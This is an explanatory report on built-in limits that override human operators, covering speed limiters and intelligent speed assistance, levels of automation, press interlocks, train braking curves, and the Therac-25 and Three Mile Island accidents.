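# Machines that limit what their operators may do: everyday automation and the loss of human control

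## What does it mean for a machine to limit its operator?

A driver on an open road presses the accelerator, but the car does not speed up, however hard the driver presses. The engine works properly and could move the car faster, but software is holding the car to a maximum speed that somebody set beforehand, perhaps the manufacturer, a hire company or a legislator.

Many machines in ordinary use treat commands this way. Airliner computers can keep a pilot from raising the nose past a set angle, industrial presses stay still while a guard is open, and manufacturers can use software updates to change what owners may do with products they have already bought. The practice is older than computers. In the eighteenth century, spinning weights limited the speed of steam engines. Sensors and software let designers attach many more conditions to a command, and they give more people some say in what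 happens when a driver presses a pedal.

In this report, the *operator* is the person giving a machine commands at the time, which excludes a passenger without controls. A *limit* is a built-in rule that stops, weakens or reverses some of the operator's commands. The operator can push through a *soft limit* or switch it off, but cannot set aside a *hard limit* while using the machine. An *override* is the act of setting a limit aside, or the control used to do so. A machine *overrules* the operator when it prevails over them.

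*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) draws the same distinction for cars, using the terms hard and soft protection, and notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may not stop all their errors. *Driving automation* (Young, Stanton and Harris, 2007) borrows the distinction from aviation, where it separated Airbus's approach from Boeing's, but acknowledges that real systems may lie on a continuum between the two.

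*Authority* and *ability* are often confused. Authority is the power to decide whose command takes effect when person and machine conflict. Ability means having the information, skill, time and physical means to use that authority well. Inagaki's comparison of two driving aids shows that a driver can have authority without ability. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, works during normal driving, and a driver who dislikes what it does can usually step in. Automatic emergency braking works in the last few seconds before a crash. To correct it, the driver would have to notice the braking, judge it wrong and intervene within those seconds, which Inagaki thought unrealistic. Drivers can therefore be unable to override a limit in practice even when they are formally allowed to. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) treats consistency between capability, authority,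 control and responsibility as a requirement of good design. Without it, a driver who has authority over the braking but no time to use it may still be held responsible for the result.

### From a number on the dashboard to no controls at all

Machines can intervene in an operator's actions to different degrees. The mildest intervention is to inform, as when a dashboard displays the local speed limit. A chime that sounds above that speed is a warning. Neither is a limit in the strict sense, because the car still carries out the driver's command. Inagaki saw merit in warnings because the machine may misjudge the situation and the driver makes the final decision. He also noted that warnings can fail when the driver has too little time, is distracted, or disregards the warning because of a reasonable but mistaken idea of what it means.

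The next kind of limit is resistance, which weakens a command without stopping it. For example, an accelerator pedal can grow stiffer the further the car goes above the speed limit, so that speeding takes a deliberate push. Refusal goes further because the command has no effect, as with the car in the opening scene.

A machine may also go beyond refusing a command and act against it. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give the example of emergency braking, which starts by itself and prevails over the human because time is short. Inagaki distinguishes drivers' errors of omission, when they fail to do something necessary, from errors of commission, when they do something they should not. Emergency braking can correct either kind. It supplies a missing action when the driver's feet are off the pedals, but it limits the driver only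 when it reverses a command, as when the car brakes while the driver is still pressing the accelerator.

In the most extreme case, the machine has no manual controls. A person riding in a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals chooses whether to get in and where to go, but is no longer an operator, because they can't give any driving commands for the machine to block.

This order ranks limits by how much of the operator's command the machine still carries out, not by how dangerous or annoying they are. Anti-lock brakes are well along the range because they release brake pressure while the driver is still pressing the pedal, yet Young and colleagues describe their operation as almost transparent to the driver. They attribute this to the fact that such systems respond only to the vehicle's own dynamics. They argue that hard limits suit functions of this kind but become risky where the right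 action depends on what is happening around the car.

### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for such arrangements came from work on remote-controlled submarines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people on the surface could direct undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that they proposed the levels because people then tended to think a system was either automated or not. Most later writers use the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which is paraphrased below.

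| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
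| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A speed limiter fits this ladder badly. Below the cap, the driver chooses the speed without help, which is level 1. At the cap, the computer decides alone, which is level 10, though for only one quantity. The mismatch is plainer at the middle levels, where the machine proposes and the person approves or vetoes, whereas with a limit the person proposes and the machine can veto. Level 3 comes closest, if the person may choose only from the machine's shortlist. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) reproduces a wording in which the computer at the top level also decides whether to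 act at all, so it can decline, but only where the human no longer has a part in the decision.

In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues divided a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In a speed limiter, a camera or satellite receiver gathers information, software works out which road the car is on and what limit applies, a rule determines whether to hold the speed, and the engine controller reduces power. An outdated map, software that confuses a motorway with the service road beside it, a badly chosen rule and a faulty controller would all feel the same to a driver pressing the pedal, but would need quite different repairs.

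*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the single scale "mind-limiting" because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. It also criticizes the US Society of Automotive Engineers for building the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars. The paper proposes two dimensions instead, with the aim of achieving both high automation and high human control. Machines that limit their operators also provide evidence for separating the two, because they can combine low automation with low human control. A few weights and a spring amount to very little automation, but they can leave a driver with no way to exceed a set speed. Young and colleagues make the related point that the question underlying all the levels is who has the final veto.

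Whether the levels predict anything is also in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan writes in his book that the original paper was never meant to guide design. The levels are best treated as a vocabulary, and a rather incomplete one for machines that refuse commands.

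### Five questions to ask of any limit

A few plain questions are more practical than a position on a scale. Who set the limit? Whom does it protect? What must the machine sense to apply it? Can the operator override it? Who can change it later? The answers can be very different for two devices that both cap a vehicle's speed.

A mechanical governor limits an engine's speed using weights that spin with the shaft and swing outwards as it turns faster. Past a certain speed, their movement works a linkage that cuts the fuel. A map-based limiter is one form of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which includes any system that reads the local speed limit and warns the driver or restrains the car above it. In the design that Young and colleagues discuss, the car finds its position by satellite, looks up the limit in a database and restricts its speed through the engine, the brakes or both.

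An engine maker or a fleet's mechanic sets the governor, usually with a screw and a spring. Credit or blame for the map-based limiter is harder to assign, because a road authority set the speed limit, a mapping company recorded it, a carmaker wrote the rule for applying it, and a legislature may have required the system.

The governor mainly protects the engine, which saves its owner money, while the map-based limiter protects people, many of them outside the car. This affects how much say the driver should have, since a person can accept a risk to himself more easily than one on behalf of a pedestrian.

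The governor and the map-based limiter differ most in how they sense. The governor responds to one quantity, the speed of a shaft, which it measures directly. It can still fail to limit speed, because on a steep descent the wheels can drive the engine past the set speed, and cutting the fuel will not hold the vehicle back. This is a *missed block*, in which a machine lets through what it was meant to stop. The map-based limiter depends on a correct position, the right road and a current database. An error in any of them can cause a missed block or the opposite, a *false block*, in which the machine stops a command that was safe or needed.

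Even perfect data about speed limits would not remove false blocks. Young and colleagues describe a driver who pulls out to overtake and then meets an oncoming car. Many drivers would briefly break the speed limit to get back into lane, and in many cases that is the safer response. A limiter that holds the car at the legal speed could make a collision more likely, because it has the correct speed limit but no information about why the driver wants to go faster. The case is hypothetical, and it does not show how often such moments occur or how many crashes a limiter prevents the rest of the time.

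A driver cannot override a sealed governor. Whether a driver can override a map-based limiter depends on its design. Young and colleagues rejected an override switch because an overtaking driver would not have time to find and press it. A stiffening pedal would avoid that delay, but they report that other designers had rejected it because drivers could press through it at any time, not only in an emergency.

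Software changes the last question most. To alter a governor, somebody has to work on that particular engine with a tool, and may have to break a seal. A new map can change the cap on thousands of cars at once. An over-the-air update, which the maker sends through a network after sale, could also turn a soft limit into a hard one. The power to limit a car's speed is separate from the power to change that limit, and a driver may have neither.

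### Limits, faults and delegated tasks

When a machine does not do what its operator wants, at least three explanations are possible. It may be applying a limit as its designers intended, it may have malfunctioned, or it may be carrying out a task that the operator handed over and has not taken back.

Cruise control belongs to the last group. The driver sets a speed, the car keeps it, and the driver can resume control at any time. De Winter and colleagues call this *traded control*, in which the human delegates a task, supervises, and occasionally takes it back. In *shared control*, person and machine work on the same task together, as when a steering wheel applies a guiding force to the driver's hands. They also count emergency braking as traded control, because the task passes between driver and car. That grouping is too broad for questions of authority, since the driver asked for cruise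 control but not for the braking. Young and colleagues likewise classify cruise control as "soft automation", although ordinary cruise control blocks nothing the driver does and lets them go faster by pressing the accelerator.

To tell a limit from a malfunction, one has to compare what the machine did with what its designers specified. The outcome is a poor guide, because a speed limiter that keeps an overtaking driver from getting past a lorry may be working exactly as specified. The fact that it worked as designed does not justify the design. A limiter that applies a village speed limit on a trunk road because its map is out of date falls between a limit and a malfunction. It has applied its rule to false information, and a mechanic would find no fault in the car to repair.

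The operator's impression may not settle whether a machine is limiting them either. Young and colleagues cite accidents of "unintended acceleration", typically in cars with automatic gearboxes, in which drivers rested a foot on the accelerator believing it was the brake. When the car surged forward, they pressed harder, until it hit an obstacle. It must have felt to them as if the car was out of control, although it had followed the pedal throughout.

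### Who holds the control that the operator loses

When a machine limits its operator, another person may still be in control. If a hire company fits a van with a device that stops it from exceeding a set speed, the company has overruled the driver. Calling this a loss of human control would hide the fact that control has moved from one person to another, and from the time of driving to the time the device was installed.

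When control moves from an operator to a machine, blame does not always move with it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how the nearest operator comes to be blamed for accidents in automated systems. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying the reactor with cooling water, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish argues that the focus on the operators left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had cut corners on maintenance and the regulators who had let them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The operators at Three Mile Island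 were not overruled by a limit, since they could switch the safety system off. But the lesson about blame also applies to hard limits, because they leave the nearest person with even less to decide.

Liu and Xu (2025) give a broader account of control in *Human-controllable AI*, written with AI systems in mind. They argue that control requires not only the right to operate a machine but also the ability to understand its decisions, intervene in them, and trace responsibility for them afterwards. In their view, a design that keeps human decisions from taking effect fundamentally undermines control. Applying this test to a speed limiter requires specifying whose decisions count, because the limiter blocks the driver's decision and carries out the road authority's. Responsibility may remain fully traceable even though the driver can no longer intervene.

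The overtaking driver is a harder case for this way of thinking. A legislator, a mapmaker and an engineer each made a choice that helped to hold the car back, but none of them chose to do so when it was beside a lorry with another vehicle approaching. They can amend the rule next month, but the driver is the only one who can see the oncoming car, and the driver's command has no effect in the two seconds that count.

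## Why do factories, trains and medical machines refuse some commands?

The overtaking driver is in trouble partly because a car in the wrong lane has no safe option. Holding its speed and stopping are both dangerous. Factory engineers usually have an easier problem, because a press or a saw hurts people mostly by moving. Once stopped, it can stay that way until somebody works out what is wrong. Engineers call this a *safe state*, and they try to build machines that enter it automatically when a part breaks or a required condition no longer holds.

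### What happens when somebody lifts the guard

A mechanical power press stores energy in a heavy flywheel. When the operator gives the command, a clutch connects the flywheel to a ram, which drives a tool down into sheet metal. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Power presses* lists amputations, crush injuries and fractures among the common injuries when a hand is in the way. To prevent them, the press has a guard in front of the tool and an *interlock*, a device that allows an action only if a condition is met. This interlock lets the ram move only if the guard is shut.

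In a typical electrical design, the operator places the metal and closes the guard, which closes a switch in the control circuit. Pressing the start button then sends current to a valve, which lets in compressed air that engages the clutch and holds the brake off. When the guard is open, the circuit is broken and the start button does nothing. If somebody lifts the guard during the stroke, the circuit breaks, the valve loses its current, the air escapes, and springs apply the brake.

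Opening a guard can stop a press in time only if the clutch can disengage partway through a stroke. WorkSafe New Zealand distinguishes presses with such clutches from full-revolution presses, which cannot stop until the ram has gone down and come back up. Opening the guard on a full-revolution press would not stop the ram in time, so a fixed or mechanically interlocked guard has to keep hands out for the whole cycle.

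The interlock's own switch can fail too. A broken wire, a loose plug or a power cut interrupts the current just as an open guard does, and the press stops. This false block interrupts production but injures no one. The dangerous failure is a switch that sticks in the closed position, because the circuit then carries current even when the guard is open. Designers reduce this risk by making the guard's movement force the contacts apart, instead of relying on a spring. They may also fit two switches and a relay that prevents a restart if the switches are in different states.

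People still have to check these machines. In *Procedures for daily inspection and testing of mechanical power presses*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls for an appointed person to inspect and test each press within the first four hours of every working period, and again after anyone sets or adjusts the tools. Under the *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, a firm must also fix any defects found in a thorough examination before using the press again.

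Stopping is a good safe state for a press because nobody's safety depends on the press running. But cutting the power is safe only where the hazard needs power, which is not true of every machine in a factory. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load if the current fails, so its designers have to keep the power on, for instance with a battery.

### A train that brakes before the driver does

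A train can also reach safety by stopping, since signals hold back the traffic behind it. But it needs so much room to stop that a system that reacts only to an obvious mistake will often act too late. *Automatic train protection* equipment supervises a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the calculation behind the common European version, the European Train Control System (ETCS). It compares older equipment, which reacts only when a train passes a signal at danger, to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

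ETCS starts from the place where the train must have stopped or slowed down and works backwards. At a constant deceleration *a*, a train moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. A train at 160 km/h whose emergency brake can be relied on for 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 1,230 metres, or about 1,410 metres on a downhill slope that takes 0.1 off the deceleration. Brakes perform differently at different speeds and the gradient changes along the line, so the onboard computer adds the two effects for each stretch and joins the results into a single curve of speed against distance, called the braking curve.

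The computer then works out, several times a second, how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now. It allows for the time the brake takes to build up force and for error in the measured speed. As the train approaches the curve, the driver gets a series of prompts:

- An indication invites the driver to start braking, early enough to stay within the permitted speed when it begins to fall.
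- If the train goes over the permitted speed, the display also shows the speed at which the system will intervene.
- An audible warning follows if the driver still has not slowed down enough.
- On trains with the optional service-brake function, the computer applies the ordinary brake first, because frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track.
- At the last point the computer commands the emergency brake. The agency describes this as the point beyond which ETCS "will bypass the human in charge".

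The driver cannot cancel that command with the brake handle. Depending on national settings, the computer withdraws it either when the train has slowed to the permitted speed or only when the train has stopped. An emergency stop order is stricter. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) defines it as braking with maximum force until the train stops.

This arrangement gives the driver much more opportunity to use his authority well than emergency braking in a car does, because he learns in advance what the machine is about to do and has time to make its intervention unnecessary.

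The calculation uses a cautious estimate of braking performance. Engineers reduce the nominal figure by one factor for variation on dry rails, which they can model statistically, and by another for wet rails, where they rely on field tests because the physics is hard to model. The often-quoted target of one failure in a billion hours covers only the onboard equipment failing to command the brakes when it should, not how well the brakes then grip.

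Cautious systems also block some safe actions. *ETCS Braking curves*, a presentation by the Czech signalling company AŽD, found that the train control system could intervene even when a train was already braking gently and would stop perhaps 30 metres short of its target. It traced the problem to two assumptions that made the braking curves more restrictive than necessary. Such an intervention delays passengers, but a speed limiter that misjudges an overtaking manoeuvre may leave the driver facing an oncoming lorry.

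No single organisation sets the limit. The infrastructure manager supplies the targets and gradients, and the train company supplies data about its brakes. Before Europe agreed on a common method, each equipment supplier used its own algorithm to calculate braking distances, and the European Railway Agency notes that these algorithms gave different results for the same type of train. Two drivers making the same approach in identical trains could therefore have been overruled at different places. These inputs all concern safe braking, unlike software that a manufacturer uses to lock a train it has sold.

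### The Therac-25 accidents

Like a press, a radiotherapy machine has a simple safe state, with the beam off. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters.

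The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays, made by firing electrons at a target. The X-ray setting used a beam current about 100 times as strong, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each setting. A third position held a mirror so that staff could aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. The main hazard was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

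An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software for most of the checking. Some protection remained outside the software, since some hardware faults could still cut the power, but no independent device confirmed the turntable's position. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

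When the software detected a fault, it refused to continue and either suspended the treatment, which required a complete reset, or paused it. A pause was a soft limit, because the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, for "proceed", up to five times. Pauses happened often, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain.

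The first known victim was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, who was having follow-up treatment after breast surgery. She felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that she had been burned, but the technician said this was not possible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. A typical treatment dose was about 200 rads. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

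Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, as was normal, and the same thing happened again. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

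AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, so it changed the design and said this had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. Canada's radiation regulator and the clinic's lawyer asked for an independent check on the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause.

That claim of improvement also did harm. When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December 1985, AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused them. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had believed this because of the new safety devices and the figure given for the improvement. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

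The cause came to light in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it within seconds. The machine displayed "beam ready". She started the treatment, but it paused with "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose, so she pressed P to resume. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom broken. Leveson and Turner report that, based on simulations, he received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient and saw the same message. That patient died within three weeks.

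Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared only when she edited the treatment settings quickly. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction that she began and finished in that time. One part of the program then kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched.

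A different error caused the last accident, at Yakima in January 1987. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th step took it back to zero. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the 86 prescribed, and he died in April from complications of the overdose.

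The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students began practising on the machine. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The hardware had protected patients by keeping the beam off every time, but because the lethal fault then caused only a nuisance, nobody had a strong reason to investigate it. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25. For this reason, Leveson and Turner treat safety as a property of the whole system, since code that is safe in one machine may not be safe in another.

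AECL's first remedy was to tell clinics to disable the cursor key. A Vancouver clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL added one, along with a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and changed dose-related faults to suspend treatment instead of pausing it. The last change would have stopped the operators in Hamilton and Tyler from pressing P, but only after a first burst had reached the patient, so the interlock was still needed to prevent that burst.

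Designers have continued to prefer software. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the hardware backups that designers still use.

### Three Mile Island and the cooling that people turned down

A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe than a press, which only has to stop. Control rods can halt the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, which water must carry away. The safety system that mattered at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania therefore had to start the flow of cooling water and keep it going.

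On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened as intended when pressure rose, then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The control-room light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 because they had been trained not to let the system fill completely, and the only water level they could read was high. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes a partial meltdown whose small radioactive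 releases had no detectable effect on health.

Preventing the operators from touching the pumps would have left other causes of the Three Mile Island accident in place. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the cooling had been kept on, but it did not treat "operator error" as the fundamental cause. In September 1977, operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had interfered with the same kind of emergency cooling after a valve stuck open. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in writing that the mistake could be very serious under other circumstances and asked for clear instructions to operators. Thirteen months later, none had gone out. In the first few minutes of the accident, more than 100 alarms sounded, and operators could not silence the unimportant ones. No instrument showed directly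 that the cooling water was turning to steam.

American plants also had a high rate of unneeded or accidental injections, according to NRC's *Issue 8 Inadvertent Actuation Safety Injection PWRs*. This was partly because operators of reactors from this manufacturer used to start the injection pumps by hand after a reactor trip (a sudden protective shutdown) to bring the water level back up. Crews who had often seen the pumps run when no coolant was leaking may have found it easier to turn them down, although the presidential commission explained the decision by training, procedures and the control room.

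The regulator, the NRC, responded within days. In *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), dated 5 April, it told plants to review their procedures so that operators would not override automatic safety actions. Operators could still override a safety system, but only if letting it run would itself make the plant unsafe, such as when injection threatened the reactor vessel.

AECL removed limits that had protected patients, while the operators at Three Mile Island overruled an automatic action that was protecting the core. In both cases, though, the people at the controls had misleading information. The Tyler operator's display showed too little radiation, and a light in the reactor control room suggested that a valve was closed. Each did what training or long habit had made normal. Operators who can overrule a machine need a way to tell when it is right, and neither control room provided one.

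### Why workers defeat guards

Pressing P was an approved procedure, but factory workers often disable the guard itself, which safety specialists call *defeating* it. In 2006 the German accident insurers reported, in a study of metalworking firms, that more than a third of all safeguards had been bypassed. DGUV, their umbrella organisation, has called the study the only systematic investigation of the subject.

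*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by DGUV in 2024, gives newer figures from a survey that DGUV's research institute ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that an average of 27.2% of machines in the companies they knew had defeated safeguards. By their estimates, on 17.2% of machines workers defeated the guard for particular tasks and then restored it, and on 10% the guard was permanently out of action, which endangered anyone who did not know. The total for wood and metal firms was 39.6%.

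These numbers do not show whether matters have improved since 2006, because the older figure counts safeguards on metalworking machines and the newer one counts machines in all sectors. The newer figure also consists of widely varying estimates from people whom DGUV recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Of those respondents, 57.3% thought that defeating safeguards had become less common over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

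Workers most often defeat safeguards while troubleshooting and clearing faults, according to 63.3% of respondents; 52.1% named setting up and adjusting, and 51.1% named repair. In all these jobs, a worker may need to stand close to the machine while watching it move or moving it very precisely. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do this, the guard prevents the work. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article from the German insurers, attributes most defeating of safeguards to such flaws in the machine's protective design.

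The type of guard makes a difference too. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as the interlocked door of a press. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV says this last figure is low because people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier stops the machine when someone reaches in, but workers don't have to open and shut a door for every piece.

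Just over half the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company. Where superiors tolerated the practice, the estimated share of affected machines was 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was 36.8%, compared with 17.9%. Part of that gap may come from the question itself, because a superior can know about a defeated safeguard only where somebody has defeated one. Some respondents (21.3%) had also seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, most often during installation and testing.

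Experts estimate that disabled or bypassed safeguards cause more than a quarter of all workplace accidents on machines, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). The report adds that most people working at such a machine know about the safeguards, but few feel at greater risk. After months without an injury, a disabled guard probably looks unnecessary, much as the Therac-25's pauses did.

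A limit that obstructs ordinary work tends not to last, however good the reasons for it. A designer who tests a guard only during normal production will miss the jams, tool changes and repairs that give workers a motive to remove it. One common solution is a separate set-up mode, in which the machine can move with the guard open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. This allows a command that the interlock would normally block, with much less danger.

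Respondents to the German survey favoured technology more. Asked what would help most, 72.4% chose "intelligent" safeguards, including cameras that can tell a person from a machine and control systems that detect a defeated guard. Another option, commitment from management, was chosen by 66.9%, and 53.5% wanted safeguards that gave people less reason or opportunity to defeat them. Detection can keep a press from starting while its guard is defeated, but the fitter will still need to see a jam to clear it.

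## Does capping a driver's speed make roads safer?

Drivers of new European cars can switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA) because the law requires manufacturers to allow it, whereas factory workers who want to get round a guard usually have to tamper with the machine. Most private drivers can therefore decline to use ISA, but the best evidence for it comes from fleet vehicles whose drivers did not have that choice.

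### How a car works out the speed limit

Most ISA systems get the speed limit from two sources, according to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* A camera behind the windscreen reads road signs, and the navigation system looks up the limit on a digital map. The software compares the two and selects one to display.

The camera and the map each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. The camera can read a temporary roadworks sign that is on no map, but it will miss a sign hidden by a lorry or an overgrown hedge. Some signs, such as one marking the start of a motorway, show no number, so the software has to supply the national limit for that kind of road. A map can fill those gaps if it is up to date and the car's position is correctly identified.

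Some speed-limiting systems warn the driver or stiffen the accelerator pedal. Others reduce engine power to hold the car near the limit until the driver overrides them.

A fixed governor uses no information about the road. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that a governor set to 65 mph will not slow a vehicle doing 65 on a street with a 25 mph limit.

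Speed governors are the only hard limit on speed that European law already imposes widely. Goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes must have one that limits them to 90 km/h. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes, because batteries push some of them over the weight threshold when an equivalent diesel van stays below it. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, opposes the change. Its paper *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026) argues that a heavier van hits with more force, whether it is electric or diesel.

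### What European law requires

The duty to fit ISA comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). It has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars sold since July 2024. The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which lets manufacturers choose among four kinds of feedback:

- A flashing symbol, followed by a sound. At a steady speed just over the limit the sound starts after six seconds, and at 30% over it starts after three. It must stop within five seconds.
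- A flashing symbol, followed by an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back for no more than 12 seconds.
- A pedal that pushes back with no flashing symbol, starting within 1.5 seconds and lasting no more than 20.
- Speed control, which starts to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds and settles the car at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. In cars and vans it may also apply the brakes gently.

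The Commission set the maximum durations to reduce annoyance. A driver who stays well above the limit and ignores the sound will hear nothing more until something changes, such as the limit dropping or the car slowing down and then speeding up again.

Only speed control holds the car back by itself, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. The Commission does not allow designs that can be overridden only by flooring the pedal. European legislators accepted that drivers could press through the limit at any time, although other designers had rejected such pedals for that reason. Under their regulation, intelligent speed assistance (ISA) must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts, which is also consistent with the treaty rules on driver control.

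Drivers must also be able to switch off the whole system, or only its warnings or speed control. It comes back on each time they start the car, so anyone who dislikes it has to switch it off on every trip. The law does not specify how easy switching it off must be. In its protocol *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance*, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, counts a function as "default on" only if turning it off takes more than a single brief push of a button.

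While the Commission was still drafting the rules, the European Cyclists' Federation objected to the audible warning, arguing that drivers find sounds the most annoying kind of feedback and would switch the system off almost automatically. The Commission kept the sound as an option but ordered manufacturers to report how much people drove with intelligent speed assistance on and off, separately for each kind of feedback. National authorities had to pass on the totals every six months for two years from July 2024. Such figures can show far better than a survey which designs drivers tolerate.

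Great Britain does not yet require intelligent speed assistance (ISA), although Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* and FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* both say that it has been mandatory in the UK since 2024. The mistake is easy to make because nearly every new car on sale in Britain has the system. Manufacturers build to similar specifications across Europe, and Northern Ireland already applies the European standards. The government consulted on a requirement for Great Britain in January 2026. In July, according to the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026), it decided to make 18 safety technologies, including ISA, compulsory on mass-produced vehicles. Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026) says that ministers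 still had to prepare the legislation, and that new models would have to comply 12 months after it came into force.

### The New York City trial

New York City's government owns more than 28,000 vehicles, and in 2022 it began fitting some of them with a stricter kind of ISA. The device uses satellite positioning and a map. For most of the trial, pressing the accelerator no longer sped up the vehicle once it was going 11 mph over the posted limit. The device did not apply the brakes. Drivers could not switch it off, but they could press a dashboard button to suspend it for 15 seconds in an emergency or when joining a fast road.

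The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, evaluated the results. Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 vehicles fitted with ISA with 270 without it, matched as closely as possible by make, model, year and city agency. They looked at the 60 days before and the 60 days after each device went live. Since a driver in a traffic jam cannot speed, they counted only the time when a vehicle was travelling no slower than 5 mph below the limit, which was about a fifth of all the driving.

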